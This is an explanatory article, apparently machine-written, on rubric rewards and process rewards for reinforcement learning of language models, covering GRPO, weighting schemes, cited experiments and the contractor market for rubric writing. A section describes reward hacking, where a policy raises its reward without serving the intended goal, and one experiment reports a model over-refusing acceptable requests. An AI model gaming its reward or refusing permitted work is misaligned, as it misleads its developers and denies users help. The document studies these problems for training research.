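# Rubrics and process rewards for training language models with reinforcement learning

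## What are rubrics and process rewards, and why are they used?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A short program can score answers to an arithmetic problem with a known solution, but no such program exists for a medical consultation or a short story. For these tasks, developers can use a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, usually weighted, that a second language model checks the response against. A long solution may contain thirty sound steps and one mistake, and a single score does not show where the mistake is. Process rewards address this by scoring the steps along the way.

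### One round of training

The model being trained is called the policy, and the base model is the policy before reinforcement learning. In each round of training, the policy produces several rollouts (complete responses or attempts at a task) for each prompt in a batch. The rollouts differ because the policy draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from a probability distribution. The reward function scores every rollout, and the algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the better rollouts and lowers it for those in the worse ones. The next round starts from the updated policy. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 rollouts per prompt from a model with seven billion parameters, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64.

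*Better* has to mean better than something. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. The result of the comparison is the advantage of rollout *i*:

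A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four rollouts receive rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The squared differences average 0.045, and the square root of that average, the standard deviation, is about 0.212. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in the first rollout gets +1.41 and becomes more likely, every token in the last becomes less likely, and the two middle rollouts don't push the probabilities of their tokens up or down.

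Because of the division, rewards of 0.53, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.47 yield the same four advantages, even though the rollouts are now almost equal. When scores are this close, a rubric scoring error of a few hundredths can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality. If all four rewards are identical, the differences are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids this by keeping only groups that contain at least one right answer and one wrong one.

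GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. It caps the benefit from changing any token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

### Verifiable rewards and what they miss

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to these rewards. A fixed rule is harder for the policy to exploit than a learned scorer, so developers can train for longer and on more data before the run goes wrong. But the need for a fixed rule limits the method to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, and rules out most writing, advice and explanation.

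Even in mathematics, checking the final answer can reward bad reasoning. Such a check is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solver who gets the correct answer, 1/4, by striking out the two sixes in 16/64. The paper sorts a four-billion-parameter model's correct answers with faulty reasoning into six types. In one, the "miracle step", the right answer appears after muddled reasoning that doesn't support it. The model may have remembered the answer. When asked for the answer alone, with no working, it had the correct one among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other types.

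Larger models from 2025 made the same kind of error. On a set of 32 questions, the count of false positives, meaning correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, was 4 out of 29 for GPT-5 and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. Those rates overstate how common the problem is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had rested on faulty reasoning. But a reward based only on the final answer gives such solutions full credit, so training reinforces the faulty reasoning behind them.

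### Preference models and single scores

The established method for open-ended tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The method works for any subject on which people have preferences. Its weakness is that nobody has written down what the score measures, and the reward model can learn to give high scores to anything that tended to accompany approval.

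Length is the best-known case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that annotators disproportionately choose long responses. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as quality. Attempts to correct this can go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics in *One Bias After Another* (2026). An older model favoured padded answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, penalised long correct answers, sometimes scoring them below shorter wrong ones. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it expressed doubt, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards agreeing with the user, and sensitivity to the order of the answers and to the writing style of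 particular language models.

A cheaper alternative, which needs no preference data, is to ask a capable language model, the judge, to mark each response from 1 to 10. Wolfe lists the usual faults of this method. Judges tend to favour longer responses, responses in a certain position in the prompt, and their own output, and they may give nearly everything the same mark. Under GRPO, a group of responses with identical marks produces no update. Asking for a single mark also leaves "good" undefined, so the judge may weigh accuracy against style differently from one response to the next.

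### A rubric, with an example

In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. They expect each criterion to be separate from the others and checkable on its own. Gunjal and colleagues write the rubric for a prompt as a list of pairs (w, c), where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

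One of their prompts concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The rubric has seven criteria, paraphrased here:

| Type | Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 5 | Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 |
| Essential | 5 | Recommends about 150 milliequivalents (mEq) over four hours |
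| Important | 4 | Explains why treatment begins with a partial correction |
| Important | 3 | Shows the calculation, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, before adjusting the dose |
| Important | 3 | Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately |
| Optional | 2 | Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis |
| Pitfall | −1 | Omits the risk of correcting the acidosis too fast |

The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one reward. Suppose a response calculates 780 mEq correctly and then recommends giving all of it. The rubric shows a pass on the formula and a fail on the dose, which a single mark of 6 out of 10 would not show. An ordinary answer check can be treated as a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1.

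Written criteria can still be wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the rubrics in this dataset using reference answers, and the 150 mEq figure comes from the reference answer. A response that gave good clinical reasons for a different dose would fail an essential criterion.

### A process reward, with an example

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers mark each line of a solution to a maths problem as positive, negative or neutral. In one example, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution uses x for the numerator and 3x − 7 for the denominator, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, rewrites this as 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands it to 5x = 6x − 14, and arrives at x = 14.

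Suppose a rollout makes an error in the expansion, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and answers 7. An outcome reward gives it zero. If other rollouts in the group succeeded, GRPO assigns the same negative advantage to every token, including those in the four correct lines before the error. A process reward can reward those four lines and penalise the fifth. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions deserve credit or blame, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents finer credit assignment as a main benefit of step scores. These scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), which developers train to score steps.

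*DeepSeekMath* also describes how to use such scores in GRPO. The algorithm normalises the scores of all steps in the group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation as before, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If a rollout has three steps with normalised scores of +1, +1 and −1, the tokens of the first step receive +1, those of the second 0, and those of the third −1. The second step scored as well as the first, but its tokens are not reinforced because the algorithm adds the third step's −1 to its +1.

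### Two separate choices

A rubric defines what counts as good, while a process reward determines which part of the rollout gets credit. Developers can combine the two by using a rubric to grade individual steps. Chen and colleagues call these process-level rubrics, as distinct from output-level rubrics, which grade the finished answer. Some designs fall in between. To address miracle steps, Mang and colleagues propose a rubric that assesses the reasoning but scores the solution as a whole. The policy receives a lower reward for an unsound argument, but the reward doesn't indicate which line to change.

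Rubrics and process rewards have different histories. Rubrics come from education, where they turn a marker's tacit sense of quality into written criteria. Feedback on steps became more prominent when *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) showed that rewarding only final answers gave similar accuracy to rewarding steps, but left more faulty reasoning behind the correct answers. Lightman and colleagues followed with harder problems and far more labels, though they used their reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles. A language model used a principle to compare pairs of responses, and a preference model trained on those comparisons supplied the reward, so the principles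 affected the reward only indirectly. Prompts for judges grew more detailed over the following years, a transition Wolfe describes as slow and without a single inventor. In 2025, HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, collected 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians for evaluating models. That same year, Gunjal and colleagues, among others, began to use prompt-specific rubrics directly as rewards.

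### Proxies and reward hacking

All these rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality that the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how each falls short. A preference model reduces many people's varied judgements to one number, an AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and an answer check does not assess the reasoning. A rubric misses anything its writers included no criterion for, so a response could satisfy the whole bicarbonate rubric and still contain a false statement about another drug.

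Such gaps may do little harm while the policy produces ordinary responses, for which reward and quality rise together. But training reinforces whatever scores highest, and strong optimisation can lead the policy to produce kinds of output that were absent from the scorer's development, for which superficial features dominate the score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking means raising the reward without serving the intended objective, or while harming it.

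Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant. Practically every useful reward is therefore hackable in principle, though a given training run may not result in hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more concrete definition, under which hacking occurs when the optimised policy ends with a lower true reward than the base policy.

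The difference shows in a run where true quality starts at 60, rises to 70, and then falls to 65 while the reward keeps rising. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, no hacking has occurred, because 65 is still above 60. Under the standard of Skalse and colleagues, the fall from 70 is enough to show that the proxy is hackable. Evaluating only the first and last checkpoints (saved states of the policy) would show a five-point gain and miss the fall from 70.

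## How is a rubric turned into a reward?

A person or a language model writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. A judge checks every rollout against the criteria, and an aggregation rule combines the judge's verdicts into one number, the reward. GRPO then turns the reward into an advantage, which it uses to update the policy.

Gunjal and colleagues automated the first two steps. They had a language model write the rubrics and asked it for 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question. It wrote 7.5 on average. They also told the model to make each criterion self-contained, so that a judge with no medical knowledge could check it by reading the response.

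### Adding up the verdicts

The usual aggregation rule is a normalised weighted sum:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

As before, w is a criterion's weight and c is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the language model's proposed weights with a fixed weight for each type of criterion: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Because the Pitfall weight is positive, a Pitfall criterion must describe avoiding the mistake. For example, "omits the risk" becomes "mentions the risk", and a response that mentions it receives the 0.9.

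Here are two possible answers to the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate. The full-dose answer correctly calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. The cautious answer recommends 150 mEq, explains why and mentions the risk, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
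| Explains the partial correction | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the base deficit as severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **5.3** | **2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51** | **3.3 / 5.3 = 0.62** |

The cautious answer scores higher, but the full-dose answer still gets half the available reward because its points for arithmetic offset the missing points for safety. One of the verdicts is also debatable, because the original criterion requires the calculation "before noting the adjusted dose" and the full-dose answer never adjusts the dose. A stricter judge would fail it on that criterion, and its reward would drop to 0.38.

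Another way to handle mistakes is to keep negative weights. The standard version, given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), subtracts the penalties in the numerator, divides by the sum of the positive weights only, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With the weights the language model first proposed for this rubric (5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1), both answers score 12/22, or 0.55, so GRPO would not favor the safe one. Clipping can also hide differences, since scores of −0.1 and −0.6 both become 0.

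Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with short and long rubrics. When the rubric score is the only reward, the division has no effect under GRPO, because all rollouts for a prompt share the same total and the advantage formula rescales the group. It matters when developers add the rubric score to other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to search for sources and write reports, gives the rubric score a weight of 0.5, format and citation quality 0.2 each, and use of the search tool 0.1. If every report in a group has perfect formatting, the format term adds 0.2 to all of them and cancels out.

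GRPO needs rewards to vary within a group of responses. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore calls for rewards that differ whenever the responses differ in quality and that keep partial credit. If only a perfect rubric score earned a reward, all the responses in a group would often receive the same reward. On the 75 difficult prompts in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest model met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks, while five models did so on less than 5%, including two that never did. A policy that performed like those five would receive zero reward for nearly every response.

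### Letting the judge combine the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to the range from 0 to 1. This method doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights. It also takes less compute, because 16 rollouts need only 16 ratings, while explicit aggregation with an average of 7.5 criteria needs 120 separate verdicts.

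With implicit aggregation, the judge can treat one failure as decisive. It could give the full-dose answer a 2 because the dose is dangerous, which the weighted sum cannot do. However, the rating doesn't show which criteria caused it, and ties are more likely in a group of 16 because the rating has only ten possible values.

In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge compares several responses side by side using the rubric and must pick a fixed number of winners, rather than scoring each response individually. This always splits the responses into winners and losers, even when they are equally good.

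### The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment

Gunjal and colleagues tested both kinds of aggregation on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024 with seven billion parameters. They built two datasets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. They trained the model for 300 steps of GRPO on one machine with eight H100 processors. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, scored the 16 rollouts for each prompt.

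They compared five ways of computing the reward:

- **Direct scoring:** the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 with no rubric.
- **Reference scoring:** the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 against a reference answer.
- **Generic rubric:** the judge applies the same four equally weighted criteria to every prompt, asking whether the response is correct, complete, concise and helpful.
- **Explicit aggregation:** the judge checks each criterion of a rubric written for the prompt, and the weighted sum combines the verdicts.
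- **Implicit aggregation:** the judge reads the rubric written for the prompt and gives one rating.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gains over direct scoring reached 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. A 7% relative gain would raise an accuracy of 35% to about 37.5%. Implicit aggregation also had a small but consistent advantage over reference scoring.

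The generic rubric underperformed. Its criteria apply to the bicarbonate question, but a judge can't learn from "contains correct information" that 780 mEq is the wrong dose. But the comparison changes two things at once, because a rubric written for the prompt is more specific and also includes facts from the reference answer, which the judge with the generic rubric never received.

The same doubt applies to the 31%, because the judge in direct scoring had no reference answer either. A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Direct scoring reached 23.9%, rubrics written without reference answers 32.0%, and rubrics written with them 35.9%. So roughly two-thirds of the gain over direct scoring came without reference answers. Reference scoring, which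 used the answers but no rubric, reached 31.7%.

The model that supplied the rewards, gpt-4o-mini, also judged the HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to score well with this particular judge would look better than it was. The benefit of rubrics also varied with the training judge. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge, rubrics raised the trained policy's score on medical data from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the corresponding scores were 24.9% and 25.0%.

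### Explicit aggregation and longer answers

A newer, larger experiment complicates the choice between the two kinds of aggregation. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model built on Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open 31-billion-parameter model. The team ran the rubric stage of training once with each kind of aggregation and compared the policies after 200 steps. HealthBench Hard is the hardest fifth of HealthBench, and HealthBench Professional consists of conversations written by physicians.

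| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |
| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

Policies trained with explicit aggregation came to write answers about twice as long as the others. NAVER's team suggests that an overall rating stops rising once the judge model rates an answer as good enough, while a weighted sum rises with every further criterion met, so the policy keeps adding material. The unadjusted benchmark also adds up criteria, which favours a policy trained on a sum. The team chose implicit aggregation for the final recipe. It trained most configurations only once, so small gaps could be chance, but the 28-point gap on the length-adjusted Hard score is not small.

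### Where the weights come from

Hand-picked weights changed little in the tests that isolated them. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so having enough criteria mattered more than ranking them. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about evaluation. With the criteria and verdicts held fixed, weighting the criteria raised accuracy by 0.27 percentage points with one judge and lowered it with the other.

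Weights matter more when the rubric has to override another reward. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI already had a reward model that scored helpfulness, but it had learned nothing about how to refuse. It did not distinguish a polite refusal from a judgemental one, or either from a response with forbidden content. The researchers wanted to correct it without collecting thousands of new human comparisons.

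One method starts with simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities and of a few combined categories, such as "ideal refusal". The weighted sum has 18 to 23 inputs, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy.

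Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that the better response in every pair beat the worse one by at least 1 in total reward. For example, if the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a response with forbidden content and 1.5 to a correct refusal, the weighted sum has to be at least 1.5 higher for the refusal. A person choosing weights by hand would have to guess how strongly the helpfulness model favours the worse response. With so few weights, the fit takes minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response would have been enough.

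Mu and colleagues tuned the grading prompts using 518 human-labelled responses, the only human labels in the whole procedure. They then used Proximal Policy Optimization to train a model roughly the size of GPT-4. Researchers on the team rated its responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | Free of unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
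| Human safety comparisons added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is high only when both are. The model trained on human comparisons never produced unsafe content but refused about one acceptable request in seven. The model trained with the rules was somewhat less safe but avoided most of those refusals. This gave it a higher F1, though a more cautious developer might not consider the change an improvement. Its F1 was also 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only model's, with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each score.

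### Checklists drawn from the instruction

Requests often contain their own criteria, such as a 200-word length, a mention of the deadline, or a formal tone. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turns such requests into lists of yes/no questions. A model asked only to extract the requirements tends to repeat the instruction, so the method first collects responses of varying quality from four small models and asks a 72-billion-parameter model to list every way those responses could fail. The same 72-billion-parameter model gives each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100.

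For each item, the judge produces 25 scores between 0 and 100, and the method averages them to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a required keyword appears, the method scores the program's result as 0 or 100 and averages it with the judge's score. The total is the weighted mean of the item scores.

The policy writes two responses per prompt, and the method uses the checklist only to choose the preferred one. Instead of passing the total to GRPO, it trains the policy with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. To avoid near-ties, the method keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item.

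Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, and from 71.4% to 75.3% on FollowBench, where a response must satisfy every constraint. Training with the same judge but no checklist gave 76.1 and 70.3%, so using a larger model as the judge does not by itself explain the gain. The paper's title somewhat overstates the results, since one of the ordinary reward models did better on both benchmarks of general conversation. Scoring took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, though using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut that to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit.

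Adding the code checks to training raised the instruction-tuned model's FollowBench score from 73.8% to 75.3% but lowered the plain base model's from 55.3% to 51.7%.

### Sending each criterion to code or to a judge

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) scores each criterion with either a program or a judge. Averaging the two would let a judge's mistake dilute an exact check. The paper covers questions about images, where the final answer may be a number that a program can check, but a judge has to read the explanation. Programs scored about 61% of the criteria.

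Code cannot easily find the answer inside a long response, so a language model extracts it first. A program then compares the extracted value with the correct one, using rules for times, lists, formulas or positions in the image. The extracting model does not see the correct value, because it might copy that value when the response contains no answer. For criteria that need judgement, the judge sees a written reference but not the image, because it might work out the answer from the image and credit the response with it.

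Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. The system wrongly gave credit to 11.5% of those that reasoned towards an answer but never stated one, compared with 15.1% without the program and 15.7% with the correct values visible. Responses designed to fool the system succeeded 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% with or without the program, so testing only those would not have shown the benefit.

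They then trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that reads images, on three datasets. With each dataset, the average over 15 benchmarks was higher than when the reward checked only the final answer, at 77.7 versus 76.4, 78.1 versus 76.4, and 78.2 versus 77.4. The base model averaged 73.5. These gains can't be credited to the routing alone, because the full system also rescales the scores and withholds the reward when essential criteria fail. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint that did best on those same 15 benchmarks, which inflates the absolute averages.

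### Putting criteria on a common scale

Criteria with equal weights can still influence the reward unequally. If scores on one criterion range from 0 to 1 and scores on another range only from 0.91 to 0.99, the first will determine nearly every comparison. This happens with text recognition scores, which vary little because a transcription with ten errors can still be more than 90% correct.

Yu and colleagues therefore rescale the scores for each criterion within the group before adding them up. If three rollouts score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 on a criterion with a pass mark of 0.5, all three pass, so the method spreads them over the upper half of the scale, as 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5. If all three had failed, it would have spread them over the lower half, because using the whole scale would give the best failure full marks.

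Rescaling can amplify a judge's mistakes, most clearly when developers standardise each criterion the way GRPO standardises rewards. If 8 of 16 rollouts meet a criterion, each rollout ends up 1 standard deviation from the mean. If 15 meet it, the one that fails ends up 3.9 standard deviations below the mean. If the judge failed that rollout by mistake, the mistake counts for more than any real difference on the evenly split criterion.

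Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured a related effect, in which criteria with equal weights influence the reward unequally. Their judge's score for a criterion is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it reflects the judge's confidence as well as its verdict. If meeting criterion A raises this score by 20 on average and meeting criterion B raises it by 5, then A has four times the influence at equal weights. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the rise averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria.

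Fan and colleagues used the true labels, which a real training run wouldn't have, to rescale each criterion so that meeting it always added 1, but this made the rankings worse. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. When meeting a criterion raises its score only slightly, the judge can often barely assess that criterion, and dividing by the small rise magnifies the noise. Their own method leaves the differences between criteria in place but caps how far any single criterion can separate two responses, using only the scores in the current GRPO group. It ranked responses better than the alternatives they tried, and using it as the reward gave the best score on WritingBench.

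*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the capability they test and keeps the groups separate during the policy update as well, so that progress on one capability isn't lost while the policy improves on another. Scores on scientific questions rose by up to 7.43 over the initial policy.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek's published methods added criteria to the reward gradually. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model itself judged answers to open-ended questions, voting several times on each answer to make the result more reliable. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the company's reward model receives general criteria, must add weighted criteria for the query, and then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. This is close to implicit aggregation, except that the reward model writes part of the rubric for each query.

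Several developers of open models report using rubrics in training. According to NAVER's report, the Chinese company Baichuan trained its 32-billion-parameter medical model, Baichuan-M2, with a simulated patient and a generator of clinical rubrics. Rubicon-Preview, built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, was trained with a large bank of rubrics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared it with its base model and found clear gains on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, but losses on IFEval and IFBench, which check whether a response follows precise instructions.

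NAVER has published a detailed, start-to-finish recipe. For the consultation part of KMed-31B, Kimi-K3, another company's model, wrote a rubric for each of 10,000 simulated conversations, half with patients or other lay users and half with clinicians. Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model that training started from, judged the responses, giving each one overall rating. In the version that answers without a written reasoning phase, this stage added 12.5 points on HealthBench Hard and 12.2 on HealthBench Professional, before any adjustment for length. The supervised training before it had added 7.6 and 8.0. A final stage, with new rubrics written during training, added another 3.1 and 1.5.

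## Who writes the criteria, and how much work does it take?

Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, while a language model wrote the ones NAVER used for training. A model can also draft criteria for experts to correct. Experts may need hours to write the criteria for one prompt, while a model needs seconds. The model writes better criteria when it has a reference answer, but someone has to supply that answer. Correcting a model's draft saves experts drafting time, but they still have to read every criterion and notice what is missing.

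### Rubrics written by experts

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, collected questions from lawyers and finance professionals and had them write a rubric for each. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, did the same for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Both projects come from Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Their figures, next to HealthBench's, are:

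| | Prompts | Criteria | Criteria per prompt | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 | 262 physicians |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 | 182 professionals |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | 25.7 | Three people per prompt |

PRBench's lawyers needed a law degree, and its finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. They based their questions on their own work or on what clients ask them. For each criterion, the writer first picked one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight within that level's range. Akyürek and colleagues chose this order to make the weights more consistent.

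A second expert then edited the rubric and sent comments back to the first. Finally, an expert who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a reason. These reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 1,200 criteria are in dispute. The figure doesn't measure omissions, because the reviewers judged only existing criteria. Two experts given the same question might still write quite different lists.

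For ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the prompt and the criteria, a second commented until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. Disagreements therefore ended in a compromise or in the third person's decision, and the finished rubric doesn't record them. ResearchRubrics uses "expert" loosely, for people with a strong scientific or technical background who were good at designing tasks. Sharma and colleagues let them choose topics they knew and did not look for a specialist in each subject.

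The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt and just over an hour per criterion. That total covers the whole benchmark, including the prompts, so the criteria alone took less.

### The market for expert criteria

AI developers buy much of this work through companies that recruit contractors, and one of the largest is Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Mercor paid contractors an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. By August the total had passed $4 million a day, shared among 30,000 contractors, according to Lora Kelley's New York Times feature *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per person per day, or an hour and a half of work at the January rate, so the average contractor works far less than full-time. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in The Information's *Handshake,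 Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Mercor's competitor Handshake, originally a job site for graduates, had nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million.

Advertised pay varies widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board page, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 listings on 5 December 2026, with most between $35 and $150. For law, medicine and finance, the same site's *AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 an hour on the highest-paying platform and $24 on the lowest-paying. These listings cover every kind of AI training work, including transcription, so they give only a rough idea of what rubric writers earn. Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is a closer match, offering $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials.

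Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 contractors for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Some of them write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some write the ideal answer that a rubric describes. OpenAI and Anthropic have been Mercor clients, but contractors usually know the buyer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to name it if they find out. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Meta among the industry's buyers.

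Workers complain mostly about insecurity and falling pay. One woman joined a project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, with each task taking several hours. It stopped two days after she started. A later, nearly identical project paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find questions that the model would fail, in the same amount of time. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and lower rates. A television writer switched off his time-tracking software and worked unpaid to appear faster. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI. Wilkins reports in the Futurism article *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay.

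These conditions can affect the data as well as the workers. One retail specialist's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to make her prompts harder, and then used another to make the text sound more human. A developer that pays for human expertise may therefore receive some machine-written material without knowing it.

Even without such problems, expert rubrics are hard to afford for a whole training set. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset contains about 155,000 criteria. At an hour per criterion and $50 an hour, contractors' pay alone would be about $8 million. If writers worked ten times as fast, it would still be about $800,000.

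### Rubrics written by a model

Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model each question with its reference answer and asked for a list of criteria. The less a reference answer contains, the less it can add to the criteria. For example, one question in their science dataset asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. o3-mini wrote seven criteria from the question and this answer.

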